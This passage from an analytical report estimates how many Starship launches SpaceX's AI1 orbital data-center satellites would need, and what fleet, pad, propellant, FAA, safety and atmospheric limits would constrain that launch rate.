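The 100 tonnes may already allow for this. In a 2020 user guide, SpaceX promised more than 100 tonnes to orbits up to 500 km high, including near-polar ones. But SpaceX wrote the guide years before V3 flew, and the S-1 doesn't specify the orbit for its figure. For AI1, the uncertainty about the orbit matters as much as the uncertainty about the satellite's mass.

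Geography could reduce the payload further. A rocket heading south from Starbase would soon be over Mexico, and steering around populated land takes propellant. SpaceX could instead launch from Florida, where Falcon 9 already reaches polar orbits by following the coast south.

The 30-degree orbits in SpaceX's FCC application would be easier to reach, because Starbase is at 26 degrees north and a launch to one of them can head almost due east. If the 100 tonnes does refer to an eastward launch, Starship could carry about two-thirds more satellites to these orbits than to a sun-synchronous orbit. But the satellites would lose about a third of their sunlight to the Earth's shadow, so the average power per launch would be about the same. SpaceX would also need more chips to use that power, and the chips would be idle whenever the satellites were in shadow, unless SpaceX added batteries and more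 panels.

Altitude is a much smaller problem than tilt, because AI1 could raise its own orbit after release, as the Starlink satellites do. Starship released those at 275 km, and climbing from there to 600 km would take a velocity change of about 180 meters per second.

Electric thrusters can do this with very little propellant. The ones on current Starlinks use solar power to expel argon several times faster than a Raptor expels its exhaust. With similar thrusters, a two-tonne AI1 would need about 15 kilograms of argon for the climb. If Ship carried the satellites to 600 km instead, the payload would fall by about 15 tonnes, and Ship would also need more propellant to come down.

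The drawback is that the climb would probably take weeks, because electric thrusters push so gently. AI1 would also have to climb farther than the next Starlinks, for which SpaceX has proposed altitudes of about 325 and 475 km, according to iTnews' *SpaceX applies to launch 100,000 Gen3 Starlink satellites* (2026). The thin air at 275 km would slow a satellite with such large panels. The dawn-dusk orbit reduces this drag, because panels that face the Sun are nearly edge-on to the direction of flight.

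The thrusters are much less useful for changing an orbit's tilt. Going from 53 degrees, a common tilt for Starlink, to 98 degrees would take a velocity change of nearly 6 kilometers a second even with an efficient high-thrust burn, more than 30 times as much as the climb. So Starship has to launch AI1 directly into an orbit with the right tilt.

### Fitting the satellites inside Ship

SpaceX has not shown what AI1 looks like when folded. Unfolded, it measures 70 meters by 20, and Ship's hull is 9 meters across. If SpaceX uses the same dispenser as for Starlink, AI1 will also have to fold flat enough to slide out through the slot-shaped door. A standard server rack is about 60 centimeters wide and more than 2 meters tall, so SpaceX would probably have to lay the computer boards out flat.

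The plan for Starlink V3 gives a rough idea of the available space. If 60 Starlink V3s fill the payload bay, 46 AI1s could each take up about 30 percent more room than a Starlink V3. SpaceX would have to fit about twice as much folded panel and radiator into that space, along with the computers. If AI1 weighed only 1.7 tonnes and SpaceX wanted to carry 58, each would have to be about as compact as a Starlink V3.

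Whether that is possible depends largely on how thin the panels are. If SpaceX folded each satellite's 600 square meters of panels into sections of 6 meters by 3, they would form about 33 layers. At 3 millimeters per layer, the panels of 46 satellites would make a stack less than 5 meters high. At 1 centimeter per layer, the stack would be about 15 meters high, before adding any radiators or computers. The radiators are harder to fold compactly because coolant has to flow through them, so every fold needs a flexible joint that won't leak.

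Payload bay space probably won't limit how many AI1s Starship can carry on early flights. If Starship can lift only 60 tonnes to AI1's orbit, each satellite could take up roughly twice as much room as a Starlink V3 and still fit. If Starship could lift 200 tonnes, it could carry 93 to 116 AI1s by mass, but SpaceX plans to fit only 60 Starlinks, so it would probably need a larger payload bay to use its full capacity.

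## How many launches a gigawatt or a terawatt needs

A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would take 143 to 179 launches of Starship V3, if each carried a full 100 tonnes. That is about as many as the 165 orbital launches SpaceX made in 2025, a company record, according to Fortune (2026). A terawatt would take a thousand times as many launches as a gigawatt.

The count comes from a single formula:

launches = power wanted ÷ (specific power × payload per launch)

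AI1's specific power is 70 kilowatts per tonne. If SpaceX meant average power, a 100-tonne load supplies 7 megawatts, so a gigawatt needs 143 launches. If it meant peak power, the average is 56 kilowatts per tonne. The same load then supplies 5.6 megawatts, and a gigawatt needs 179 launches.

| Average computing power | AI1 satellites | Total mass | Launches at 100 tonnes | Pace if spread over one year |
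|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8,300 | 14,300 to 17,900 tonnes | 143 to 179 | one every 2 to 2.5 days |
| 10 GW | 83,000 | 143,000 to 179,000 tonnes | 1,430 to 1,790 | 4 to 5 a day |
| 100 GW | 833,000 | 1.4 to 1.8 million tonnes | 14,300 to 17,900 | 39 to 49 a day |
| 1 TW | 8.3 million | 14 to 18 million tonnes | 143,000 to 179,000 | 391 to 489 a day |

Doubling both a satellite's power and its mass doesn't change the number of launches per gigawatt, so Musk's July revision of AI1 reduces that number only if the new design is lighter per kilowatt. In the best case, which is unlikely, the new satellite would average 160 kilowatts and weigh no more than the June design, and a gigawatt would take 107 to 134 launches.

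Payload matters as much as specific power. If Starship can lift only 60 tonnes to AI1's near-polar orbit, a gigawatt takes 238 to 298 launches. At the roughly 52 tonnes that Starship carried on Flights 14 and 15, it takes 275 to 343. A future Starship that carried 200 tonnes would need 71 to 89. These counts assume that every launch succeeds and every satellite works, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher.

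A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would run more chips than a gigawatt power plant can run on the ground. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk said that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity on the ground, according to Slashdot's *Musk Predicts SpaceX Will Launch More AI Compute Per Year*. That figure includes networking, storage, cooling on the hottest day of the year and spare generators. An AI1 would run 72 of these chips on its 120 kilowatts, so 330,000 would fit on about 4,600 satellites, which would take 79 to 98 launches. SpaceX's true advantage is probably smaller, since satellites need storage and spares too.

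### How much the world launches now

SpaceX reports in its S-1 that the world launched about 2,600 tonnes to orbit in 2025, more than 80 percent of it on SpaceX rockets. SpaceX therefore launched at least 2,100 tonnes, or about 13 tonnes per launch. In the June video about AI1, Musk put the company's current share at 85 to 90 percent, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). That share of the 2025 total would be 2,200 to 2,300 tonnes.

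A gigawatt of AI1s would weigh about six times as much as everything the world launched in 2025, and about twice as much as everything SpaceX had launched by the end of March 2026, which was 7,400 tonnes on roughly 650 flights.

One gigawatt seems out of reach from those figures mostly because Falcon 9 is small. About 21 full Starships could have carried all the mass SpaceX launched in 2025. SpaceX already knows how to operate 165 flights a year, and that many Starship flights would be enough to launch a gigawatt of AI1s. However, it has flown Starship V3 only four times so far, and it plans to go far beyond one gigawatt.

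### The target of 100 gigawatts a year

SpaceX says in its S-1 that its goal "over time" is "to launch 100 gigawatts of compute to space each year." It says this would take "thousands of launches per year" and about one million tonnes of satellites (S-1, quoted in Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026, *To Boldly Go*).

Those numbers work out to 100 kilowatts per tonne, which SpaceX plans for its later satellites. At 100 tonnes per flight, launching a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 flights, or one every 53 minutes.

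A million tonnes of AI1s would supply only 56 to 70 gigawatts, and reaching 100 gigawatts would take at least 4,300 more launches a year than the S-1's numbers imply. Even the satellite described in the S-1 might need more than 10,000 launches, because SpaceX calls the 100 kilowatts "compute power" without saying whether that is average or peak. If it is peak, and the average is four-fifths of the peak, as on AI1, the number of launches rises to 12,500.

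SpaceX says its goal rests on "reasoned engineering analyses" and existing solar technology, and that it is still refining each satellite's panel area and mass. In the June video, Musk said that both the solar panels and the radiators could probably perform better than SpaceX assumed for AI1. But SpaceX would have to cut the mass per kilowatt by 30 to 44 percent to get from AI1 to the S-1 figure. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Notes on space GPUs* estimates that Starlink satellites produce about 50 kilowatts per tonne. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts would take 20,000 launches.

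Musk used the same numbers in February, when SpaceX absorbed xAI. He told employees that launching a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually, according to GMT8 Press. But he was assuming a larger rocket that would lift 200 tons and launch every hour. It would carry about 1.75 million tons a year, well over the million the plan needs. The S-1 calculation uses Starship V3's payload of 100 tonnes, and hourly launches of that size would deliver only 876,000 tonnes a year.

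In the interview with Patel that month, Musk agreed that 100 gigawatts would take about 10,000 launches a year and said SpaceX might eventually make 20,000 to 30,000. He also predicted "a few hundred gigawatts per year" within about five years, which is consistent with those launch rates, since 30,000 launches of the S-1's satellites would carry 300 gigawatts. Musk has also said on X that Starship should be able to deliver 300 gigawatts a year, as Bose (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis*. With AI1s, that would take 43,000 to 54,000 launches a year, or one every 10 to 12 minutes.

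In the June video, Musk attached dates to the plan:

| Musk's target date | Yearly rate | Launches a year with AI1 | Launches a year at 100 kW per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 GW | 143 to 179 | 100 |
| About the end of 2028 | 10 GW | 1,430 to 1,790 | 1,000 |
| About the end of 2029 | 100 GW | 14,300 to 17,900 | 10,000 |

Musk told viewers to take these dates "with a grain of salt" and said they were not a promise. The targets are also annualized rates, meaning the pace at that moment projected over a full year. SpaceX could claim to have met the first one by launching 12 to 15 loads of AI1s in December 2027, without having put a gigawatt in orbit. That would still require a launch about every two days and the production of about 23 satellites a day. TechSpot reports that SpaceX intends its new satellite factory to support roughly a gigawatt a year by late 2027, which matches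 the launch target.

The later steps require faster growth than spaceflight has ever had. Musk expects SpaceX to go from launching about 2,500 tons a year to a million in about three years, a 400-fold increase. According to SpaceX's figures, the mass launched worldwide each year grew about twelvefold between 2012 and 2025, and SpaceX accounted for most of that growth.

SpaceX gives itself some room in the S-1. It describes 10 gigawatts a year as a smaller case that could still be a good business, and says it could succeed at "significantly more modest volumes" than 100. Ten gigawatts a year is still 1,000 launches with the S-1's satellites. Liao, in *America Unpacked #11*, an outside analysis, expects the tonnage that rockets can lift to hold orbital AI to a few gigawatts within five years. Three gigawatts of AI1s would take about 430 to 540 full launches, or roughly 100 a year over that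 period, so even this skeptical forecast assumes that Starship becomes a busy rocket. (What might hold the launch rate down is the subject of the next section.)

To meet a target of 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would have to launch 833,000 satellites of AI1's size annually, and it would reach its FCC license's limit of one million in about 14 months. SpaceX would need much more powerful satellites or permission to launch more of them. It seems to expect to need at least the permission, since its S-1 mentions constellations "with potentially millions of satellites."

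### Replacing old satellites

SpaceX would have to keep launching satellites after the constellation is complete. In its January application to the FCC, it gave the satellites an expected "operational life of five years," as quoted in *Orbital Satellite Operational Lifetime*, an online research note. A million AI1s would supply 120 gigawatts. With a five-year life, maintaining that capacity would require replacing 200,000 satellites, or 24 gigawatts, every year.

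| Working life | Satellites replaced per year | Launches per year at 100 tonnes | Launches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 286,000 | 4,900 to 6,100 | 13 to 17 |
| 5 years | 200,000 | 3,400 to 4,300 | 9 to 12 |
| 7 years | 143,000 | 2,400 to 3,100 | 7 to 8 |

Five years is a reasonable middle estimate of a satellite's working life. *Orbital Satellite Operational Lifetime* notes that Starlink satellites are designed to last about that long, and that large data center companies write off their AI chips over five to six years. It finds that radiation is not the main limit, because a centimeter of aluminum would keep the five-year dose far below what modern chips tolerate. Its cautious estimate of 3.5 years allows for flaws in a first design. SpaceX has had such flaws before, and retired more than 500 early Starlinks before they were five years old.

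Chips may become outdated before they fail. SpaceX plans to move older satellites to lighter work and retire those it no longer needs, and it warns in the S-1 that this could happen before the end of their estimated useful lives. Sunlight costs nothing, so there is little reason to switch off a working satellite while the constellation is small. Once SpaceX reaches a million satellites, though, each old one takes up a place in the license that a better one could use.

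Maintaining an orbital data center requires more launches, because satellites whose computers fail have to be replaced. SpaceX says in the S-1 that it doesn't expect to repair processors in space. In his February message to employees, however, Musk described the added computing as needing no ongoing operation or maintenance.

Retirement also limits how large the constellation can grow. If SpaceX launched 100 gigawatts every year and each satellite lasted five years, the total would level off at 500 gigawatts, because each year's launches would then only replace the satellites being retired. To reach 500 gigawatts with a million satellites, each would need to average 500 kilowatts, about four times as much as AI1.

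The same arithmetic applies to the FCC's 2040 deadline for all one million satellites. If each satellite lasts five years, only those launched in the five years before the deadline will still be working when it arrives. To have a million working at once, SpaceX would therefore have to launch an average of at least 200,000 a year from late 2035 until the deadline, however many it had launched earlier.

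Amazon, whose Leo satellite network competes with Starlink, raised the replacement problem when it asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application. *Amazon Leo urges FCC to block Musk’s 1m satellite plan* (Forrester, 2026) reports Amazon's argument that deployment "would take centuries" even with all of the world's launch capacity. Amazon counted a record 4,526 satellites launched worldwide in 2025, according to Techstrong IT's *Amazon Pushes Regulators to Block Musk’s SpaceX Satellite Plan*. At that pace, launching a million would take about 220 years. But with a five-year satellite life, the constellation would stop growing at about 23,000 and never reach a million.

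Amazon is right about launch capacity in 2025, but that is a weak argument against a plan built around a new rocket. Replacing 200,000 satellites a year would take 44 times as many satellites as the world launched in 2025, but only 21 to 26 times as many launches as SpaceX made that year, because each Starship would carry dozens of satellites. The mass launched would be 130 to 165 times the 2025 world total, a far larger increase than Amazon's comparison suggests, because an AI1 weighs several times as much as the average satellite launched that year.

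SpaceX would also have to dispose of the old satellites. It recently burned up 260 Starlinks in the atmosphere over six months, TechSpot reports. Ars Technica's *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) calculates from a May filing that, of 200,000 AI satellites retired each year, about 40,000 would burn up. SpaceX might move some or all of the other 160,000 to a distant disposal orbit. Either way, each satellite has to launch with the propellant for its disposal, which adds a little to its mass.

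### A terawatt, from the Earth or the Moon

"A terawatt" can mean the size of the constellation or the amount SpaceX adds each year. If satellites last five years, maintaining a one-terawatt constellation would take 200 gigawatts of replacement AI1s a year, or 29,000 to 36,000 Starship launches. Adding a terawatt every year would take five times as many launches, and the constellation would eventually reach five terawatts.

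When Musk talks about a terawatt, he usually means launching a terawatt of satellites every year. The February message to employees said that launching this much from Earth would ultimately be feasible. In the June video, Musk again presented it as the step after 100 gigawatts, and pointed out that a terawatt is twice the electricity consumption of the United States. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, the satellites launched each year would weigh 10 million tonnes. Launching them would take 100,000 flights of Starship V3, or 50,000 flights of a version that carries 200 tonnes, which is still one every ten and a half minutes. Musk's hourly launches of that larger rocket would supply less than a fifth of a terawatt a year.

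SpaceX is more cautious in the S-1. It treats 100 gigawatts a year as the long-term ambition for launches from Earth, and says that a presence on the Moon "will enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth." Musk brought in the Moon only for growth beyond a terawatt a year. The S-1 probably deserves more weight, because a company is legally answerable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. On that reading, SpaceX's worked-out target for Starship is 100 gigawatts a year, while Musk hopes to launch a terawatt a year from Earth.

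(The S-1 also mentions a terawatt in connection with Terafab, a planned chip factory that SpaceX is developing with Tesla and Intel. Its long-term goal is to make a terawatt of computing hardware a year. Some of those chips would go into Tesla's cars and robots, so this is not a target for launches.)

The Moon is attractive because it is much easier to leave than the Earth. It has no atmosphere and a sixth of the Earth's gravity, and its escape speed is about 2.4 kilometers a second, less than a third of the speed needed to orbit the Earth. SpaceX wants to build factories there that would make satellites from lunar material. A mass driver, a long track that accelerates its cargo with electromagnets, would then launch them into deep space without a rocket. Musk said this was the only way SpaceX could see to reach a thousand terawatts a year.

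Musk suggested that SpaceX might make the panels and radiators on the Moon and bring the chips from Earth. That could work at a terawatt a year, but at a thousand terawatts a year the chip factories would have to be on the Moon too. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a thousand terawatts of satellites would weigh 10 billion tonnes. If the chips made up just 1 percent of that, Starship would have to lift 100 million tonnes of them a year, which would take a million launches, not counting the flights needed to refuel ships bound for the Moon.

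SpaceX's board granted Musk 60.4 million additional shares on condition that the company deploys orbital data centers with 100 terawatts of computing capacity, according to SpaceWar. Launching that much capacity from Earth would take 10 million Starship flights, even with the S-1's lighter satellites. At the S-1's pace of 10,000 launches a year, the constellation would level off at half a terawatt.

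## What limits how often Starship can fly

SpaceX's S-1 plan for 100 gigawatts a year would take 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day. SpaceX launched four Starships in the first eleven months of 2026. To fly more often, it needs more rockets, pads, propellant and permits, and whichever is scarcest limits the launch rate. SpaceX lists nearly all of these in its S-1 as things it still has to build or obtain.

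A shortage of flight-ready rockets currently limits how often Starship can fly. According to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), SpaceX is already permitted to launch 25 Starships a year from Texas, and it has used less than a fifth of that allowance. Permits would become the limit at somewhere between 70 and 150 launches a year. Above roughly 600 launches a year, SpaceX would need a spaceport in Louisiana that it has not started building.

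| | Now | For 10,000 launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | about 5 new ones a year, none reflown | a fleet of 27 to 822 |
| Pads | 2 in Texas, 3 planned or under construction in Florida | 15 pads, each launching about twice a day |
| Propellant | about 21,000 tonnes for the four flights of 2026 | 52 million tonnes |
| FAA limit | 25 launches a year in Texas | 10,000 across all sites |

### Ships and boosters

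The fleet size SpaceX needs is the number of launches per day multiplied by the number of days between each vehicle's flights. If each Ship flies every ten days, 27 launches a day require about 270 Ships.

| Days between flights of one Ship | Ships needed | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | none |
| 10 | 274 | the fastest reflight of a Falcon 9 booster, nine days |
| 30 | 822 | a busy Falcon 9 booster |
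| 131 | about 3,600 | the fastest reflight of a Starship booster |

The one-day figure is close to impossible for the kind of mission SpaceX has flown so far. Flight 15 lasted 22.5 hours, which would leave 90 minutes to lower Ship from the tower's arms, inspect it, stack it on a booster, load it with satellites and fill its tanks.

Ship spends most of that time waiting for the Earth's rotation to bring Starbase back under its orbit, which happens only twice a day. Ship also has to be at the right point in its orbit when that happens, and it can steer only a short distance sideways during reentry. On Flight 15, it made 14 orbits before coming down, according to a Euronews figure that EconoTimes repeated.

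AI1's near-polar orbit would help Ship return sooner. A launch site in Texas or Florida passes under such an orbit about every 12 hours, so Ship could return within half a day if the FAA let it approach from the north on some flights and from the south on others. More landing sites would also shorten the wait. The FAA has already reviewed a path for Ships launched in Florida to land in Texas, according to its page on the Texas site, *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. Two days between a Ship's flights is a more sensible best case than one, and would require a fleet of about 55 Ships.

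Boosters don't have this wait because they return within minutes. SpaceX could in principle run 27 launches a day with fewer boosters than Ships, but it has never reflown a Starship booster in less than four months.

Judging by serial numbers, SpaceX has built roughly five Ships a year, including some that never flew. It flew Ship 24 in April 2023 and Ship 42 in November 2026, according to NextLiftoff's flight-by-flight list, *Starship launches*. At five a year, a fleet of 274 would take 55 years to build. SpaceX plans to speed up. It is building a factory at Starbase called Gigabay, with 24 work cells for assembling and refurbishing Starships, according to Hong (2026), in *SpaceX says it’s building its largest spaceport yet, committing $100 billion*.

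A full fleet also needs steady replacement, because vehicles crash and wear out. Falcon 9's most-used booster has flown 35 times, more than any other orbital rocket stage that lands on its own engines. If every Ship and booster managed 35 flights, 10,000 launches a year would use up about 290 of each, which together have more than 11,000 engines. If crashes destroyed each stage on 1% of its flights, SpaceX would lose another 100 Ships and 100 boosters a year.

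The current loss rate is far higher. Counting all versions, SpaceX has planned booster catches on five flights and made three. That is respectable for a test program, but at that rate a booster would fly two or three times on average before being lost.

### Pads

SpaceX has two Starship pads in Texas. The first served the older versions, and SpaceX began rebuilding it for V3 after Flight 11. V3 first flew from the second. SpaceX plans three pads in Florida, one at Launch Complex 39A in NASA's Kennedy Space Center and two at Space Launch Complex 37 on the neighboring Space Force base.

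The Florida pads are late. In March 2025, SpaceX planned to finish the pad at 39A by the end of that year, according to Florida Media Now's *SpaceX Announces Major Expansion In Florida* (2025). No Starship had flown from Florida by early December 2026. The first Florida launch on NextLiftoff's schedule is a lunar lander test, no earlier than June 2027.

With five pads, 10,000 launches a year would require each pad to launch 5.5 times a day, or once every four and a half hours. In 2025, SpaceX launched 165 Falcon rockets from three pads, about one a week from each.

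SpaceX's answer is Louisiana. In August 2026 it announced a $100 billion spaceport at Pecan Island, on the Gulf Coast. Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus*, the state's announcement, describes five launch complexes with two pads each. Musk wrote on X that the site would "ultimately have over a dozen launch towers" and allow more than 30 flights a day, Hong reports. Thirty a day is about 11,000 a year, so this one site could in theory carry the whole 100-gigawatt plan. (The extra towers may be for catching only.)

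Louisiana's ten pads would bring the total to 15, and each would launch about every 13 hours. In that time a crew would have to catch a booster, check it, put a Ship on top and pump in more than 5,000 tonnes of propellant. If the same tower also catches Ships, it would handle a launch and two catches in each cycle. This is physically possible, but no one has come near that pace with a rocket of any size. Musk's own figure for Louisiana would require even faster work.

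Catching rockets at the pad also puts the pad at risk. Ten thousand launches a year mean 20,000 landings. If one in a thousand ended in a crash at the tower, SpaceX would lose the use of a pad about every 18 days. Repairs can be slow. After Flight 1 tore up its pad in April 2023, SpaceX took seven months to launch again, although it was also fixing the rocket. SpaceX warns in the S-1 that losing its pads for an extended period could keep it from meeting its goals.

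Timing is the bigger problem with the Louisiana site. SpaceX expects to start construction in 2027 and to launch from there in 2029 at the earliest. Musk aims to reach a rate of 100 gigawatts a year around the end of 2029. To meet that target, the site would have to go from its first launch to dozens a day within months.

### Propellant

Starship's booster holds about 3,650 tonnes of propellant and the upper stage roughly 1,600. Raptor engines burn about 3.6 tonnes of oxygen for each tonne of methane, so a launch takes around 1,100 tonnes of methane and 4,100 tonnes of oxygen. Ten thousand launches would take 11 million tonnes of methane and 41 million tonnes of oxygen, not counting evaporation.

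The United States has enough natural gas. It produces around 750 million tonnes a year, mostly methane, and Starship would use about 11 million tonnes, or 1.5 percent. Purifying the gas and chilling it into a liquid would be harder. Starship would need about a tenth as much liquefied gas as the country exports each year, and the export industry has spent many years and many billions of dollars building its plants.

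Supplying the oxygen would be a bigger task, even though it comes from air. The largest air separation plants make about 5,000 tonnes of oxygen a day. SpaceX would need the output of 22 of them, all liquefied, which takes extra energy. Together they would use about 2 gigawatts of electricity around the clock. That is small compared with the 100 gigawatts the program would put in orbit every year, but SpaceX's main argument for going to orbit is that power on the ground is hard to get.

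Delivering propellant is the nearer obstacle. Until SpaceX builds a liquefaction plant at 39A, contractors will truck in the methane and oxygen, according to the FAA's environmental decision on that pad, *Record of Decision for SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle*. A tanker carries about 20 tonnes, so each launch needs about 260 truckloads. At the 44 launches a year in the FAA's decision, that would be about 31 trucks a day, which is inconvenient but workable. At 27 launches a day, it would be about 7,000.

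Any site with a high launch rate therefore has to make its own propellant. SpaceX plans to do that in Louisiana, and the state cites its abundant natural gas as a reason the company chose it. Louisiana Economic Development's fact sheet *SpaceX in Louisiana* (2026) describes a "self-sustaining spaceport" with its own propellant production, power generation and deep-water shipping. The fact sheet doesn't give the propellant plant's output, so the number of launches a day it would support can't be estimated from it.

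### What the FAA allows

Before the FAA issues or changes a launch license, it reviews the environmental effects of a specific number of launches per year from each site. SpaceX needs another review to exceed that number.

| Site | Launches a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | approved |
| Starbase, Texas | 100, later 456 | review began in October 2026 |
| Launch Complex 39A, Florida | 44 | FAA environmental review complete |
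| Space Launch Complex 37, Florida | 76 | covered by a separate review |
| Pecan Island, Louisiana | "thousands" | SpaceX's plan |

The figure for Complex 37 comes from NASASpaceflight's *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A* (2026). The FAA says in its decision on 39A that finishing an environmental review doesn't guarantee a license. SpaceX must also meet the agency's safety, risk and insurance requirements.

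With the present limit in Texas and both Florida sites in full use, SpaceX could launch 145 Starships a year. If the FAA also approves everything SpaceX wants in Texas, the total rises to 576. That is huge by today's standards but about 6 percent of 10,000 launches a year. It is also less than the 1,000 or more a year needed to meet Musk's target for the end of 2028, and the Louisiana site won't be open by then. SpaceX could launch at that pace for a few months without exceeding an annual limit, but it could not sustain it without a bigger rocket.

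The Texas review is at its first stage, in which the FAA asks the public what to study. The agency moved its November meetings online and extended the comment deadline to December 7, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026). The FAA will then release a draft and take another round of comments. The last increase, to 25 launches a year, took about nine months from the first draft to approval.

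In the second phase, SpaceX proposes to launch only from Monday to Friday, averaging nearly two launches a weekday. There would also be 912 landings a year, so people nearby would hear rockets several times on a typical weekday. The FAA assumes for its analysis that half of the launches and landings will be between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.

The Texas proposal also limits launch direction, which matters more for AI1 than the launch count. It covers headings between 40 and 115 degrees, from northeast to a little south of east. From Starbase, those headings lead to orbits tilted between 26 and about 55 degrees to the equator. AI1's sun-synchronous orbit needs a heading slightly west of south, far outside that range, and turning that much in flight would take so much propellant that Starship could carry little or no payload.

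So the 456 launches would suit Starlink, refueling flights and perhaps the AI satellites that SpaceX wants in 30-degree orbits. Until the Louisiana site at Pecan Island opens, AI1's main orbit would depend on Florida, and only if the FAA approves a southward path for Starship from there. Florida would allow at most 120 launches a year, which could carry 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts of AI1 satellites at a full 100 tonnes per launch. Pecan Island is better placed because it has more than 1,000 km of open water to the south.

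#### Airspace and accidents

The FAA closes airspace around each launch and reentry so that no aircraft is under a rocket that might break up. The closed areas can be large, and for Flight 9 they included airspace over parts of the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos Islands. Occasional closures delay some flights, but at 10,000 launches a year, a Starship would leave every 53 minutes, and closures longer than that would overlap if the rockets used the same path. Airlines would lose that airspace permanently unless the FAA could make the closures much shorter or smaller.

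FAA approval for Ships to reenter and return to the launch site is a newer issue. SpaceX wrote in its June S-1 that FAA rules did not permit this, so it would need a waiver. It evidently got permission for Flight 15. Whether the FAA routinely allows these returns will probably depend on how reliably Ships come back, since each one descends toward Texas over populated land.

Accidents could limit the flight rate even more. The mishap investigation after Flight 12 grounded Starship for up to seven weeks. At 27 launches a day, a seven-week pause would cancel more than 1,300 flights.

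At 10,000 launches a year, one mishap per thousand launches would mean ten mishaps a year, even though that is a better record than the "over 99%" success rate SpaceX reports for Falcon. Ten pauses of seven weeks would add up to more than a year. The FAA can move faster, as it did when Falcon 9 returned to flight about two weeks after an upper stage failed in July 2024. But even ten two-week pauses would ground Starship for 20 weeks a year. Either Starship has to become far safer than any rocket in history, or the FAA has to treat a lost rocket more like an airliner accident, after which the rest of the fleet usually keeps flying.

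The government may loosen some of these limits. In July 2026 the FAA proposed easing environmental reviews of commercial launches (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*). The proposal would let the agency waive requirements from 13 federal laws, including the National Environmental Policy Act, the basis for the reviews that set the yearly limits.

Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, objects that such reviews are how people learn what a launch does to its surroundings. Johnson also notes that the FAA's projections of future launches range from 500 to 10,000 a year. This twentyfold range makes it hard to judge the effect of dropping a review. If the FAA adopts the rule, the limits in the table could disappear quickly, though SpaceX would still need safety approval for every site.

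### Effects on the atmosphere

No regulator currently restricts Starship launches over their effects on the upper atmosphere. The FAA left climate change and cumulative effects out of its final review of 39A, citing executive orders and Supreme Court decisions. Its announced topics for the Texas review include air quality but not the climate or the ozone layer. Scientists would have to find any such limit, and governments would then have to impose it.

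Starship's carbon dioxide emissions are a minor issue. Each launch burns 1,100 tonnes of methane and produces about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so 10,000 launches would emit 30 million tonnes, around 3 percent of what airlines emit in a year.

Unlike other sources, rockets release much of their exhaust in the stratosphere and above, where it can stay for years. Laura Revell of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and colleagues calculated in 2025 that about 2,000 launches a year would thin the ozone layer by 0.3 percent on average, and by nearly 4 percent over Antarctica in spring. Their estimate can't simply be scaled up to 10,000 Starship launches a year, because most of the damage in their model came from chlorine, which solid-fuel boosters emit, and from soot, which kerosene engines produce in quantity. Methane engines emit no chlorine and probably much less soot. However,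 soot from large methane engines has rarely been measured in flight, and even a small amount per launch could add up over 10,000 launches.

A closer comparison is a 2017 study in which Erik Larson and colleagues modeled 100,000 flights a year by a reusable hydrogen-fueled vehicle, whose exhaust is almost all water, with no soot or chlorine. They found that the flights would add about 10 percent more water vapor to the stratosphere and reduce ozone worldwide by 0.5 percent. Much of the ozone loss came from nitrogen oxides, which form when a returning vehicle heats the air around it. Starship would also release water vapor and produce nitrogen oxides on reentry, with modest global effects. Because it is much bigger than the vehicle in the study, 10,000 flights a year could release a similar amount of water, about 25 million tonnes. Perhaps 15 million tonnes of that would end up in the stratosphere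 or higher, a tenth of what the Hunga Tonga volcano injected in 2022.

The satellites may be a bigger concern than the rockets. When a satellite burns up, its aluminum turns into fine particles of aluminum oxide, which can warm the air and help destroy ozone. José Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of these particles. If SpaceX launched a million tonnes of satellites a year, about the same mass would eventually retire each year. Ars Technica's figures for SpaceX's disposal plan imply that a fifth of it would burn up. That would produce about 24,000 tonnes of aluminum oxide a year, if AI1 satellites contain a similar share of aluminum.

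A 2025 study by Christopher Maloney and colleagues modeled the release of 10,000 tonnes of aluminum oxide a year from satellites burning up in the atmosphere. It found that this could warm parts of the upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C and change the winds around the poles. SpaceX could reduce the amount by sending more satellites to distant disposal orbits, but each would need extra propellant, and dead satellites would accumulate there.

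### Other demands on Starship

Besides AI1, SpaceX needs Starship to launch Starlink V3 satellites and, from 2027, a new generation of satellites that connect directly to phones. Falcon 9 can't launch either type, so any shortage of Starship capacity holds up a business that already makes money.

SpaceX has applied to fly 100,000 next-generation Starlinks. If each lasts about five years, SpaceX will have to launch 20,000 a year to maintain the network. That takes 333 Starship flights a year with 60 satellites aboard, or about 770 with the 26 it carries now. Even 333 is more than half of the 576 launches a year that SpaceX could make if the FAA approved all its plans for Texas and Florida. Starlink and AI1 need different orbits, though, so Starlink could use the Texas launches that AI1 can't.

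NASA plans to test SpaceX's lunar lander in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land astronauts on the Moon with it in 2028, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s AI pivot promises the stars. Could it cost NASA the moon?*. George Sowers, a former rocket engineer at the Colorado School of Mines, estimated in Scientific American's *SpaceX’s targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn’t happened yet* that each landing would need 14 orbital refuelings. Counting the landers themselves, a practice landing and a crewed one would take about 30 launches, about twice as many as SpaceX has managed in total since Starship's debut. The tankers also have to launch fairly soon after one another, because the propellant already in orbit slowly boils away.

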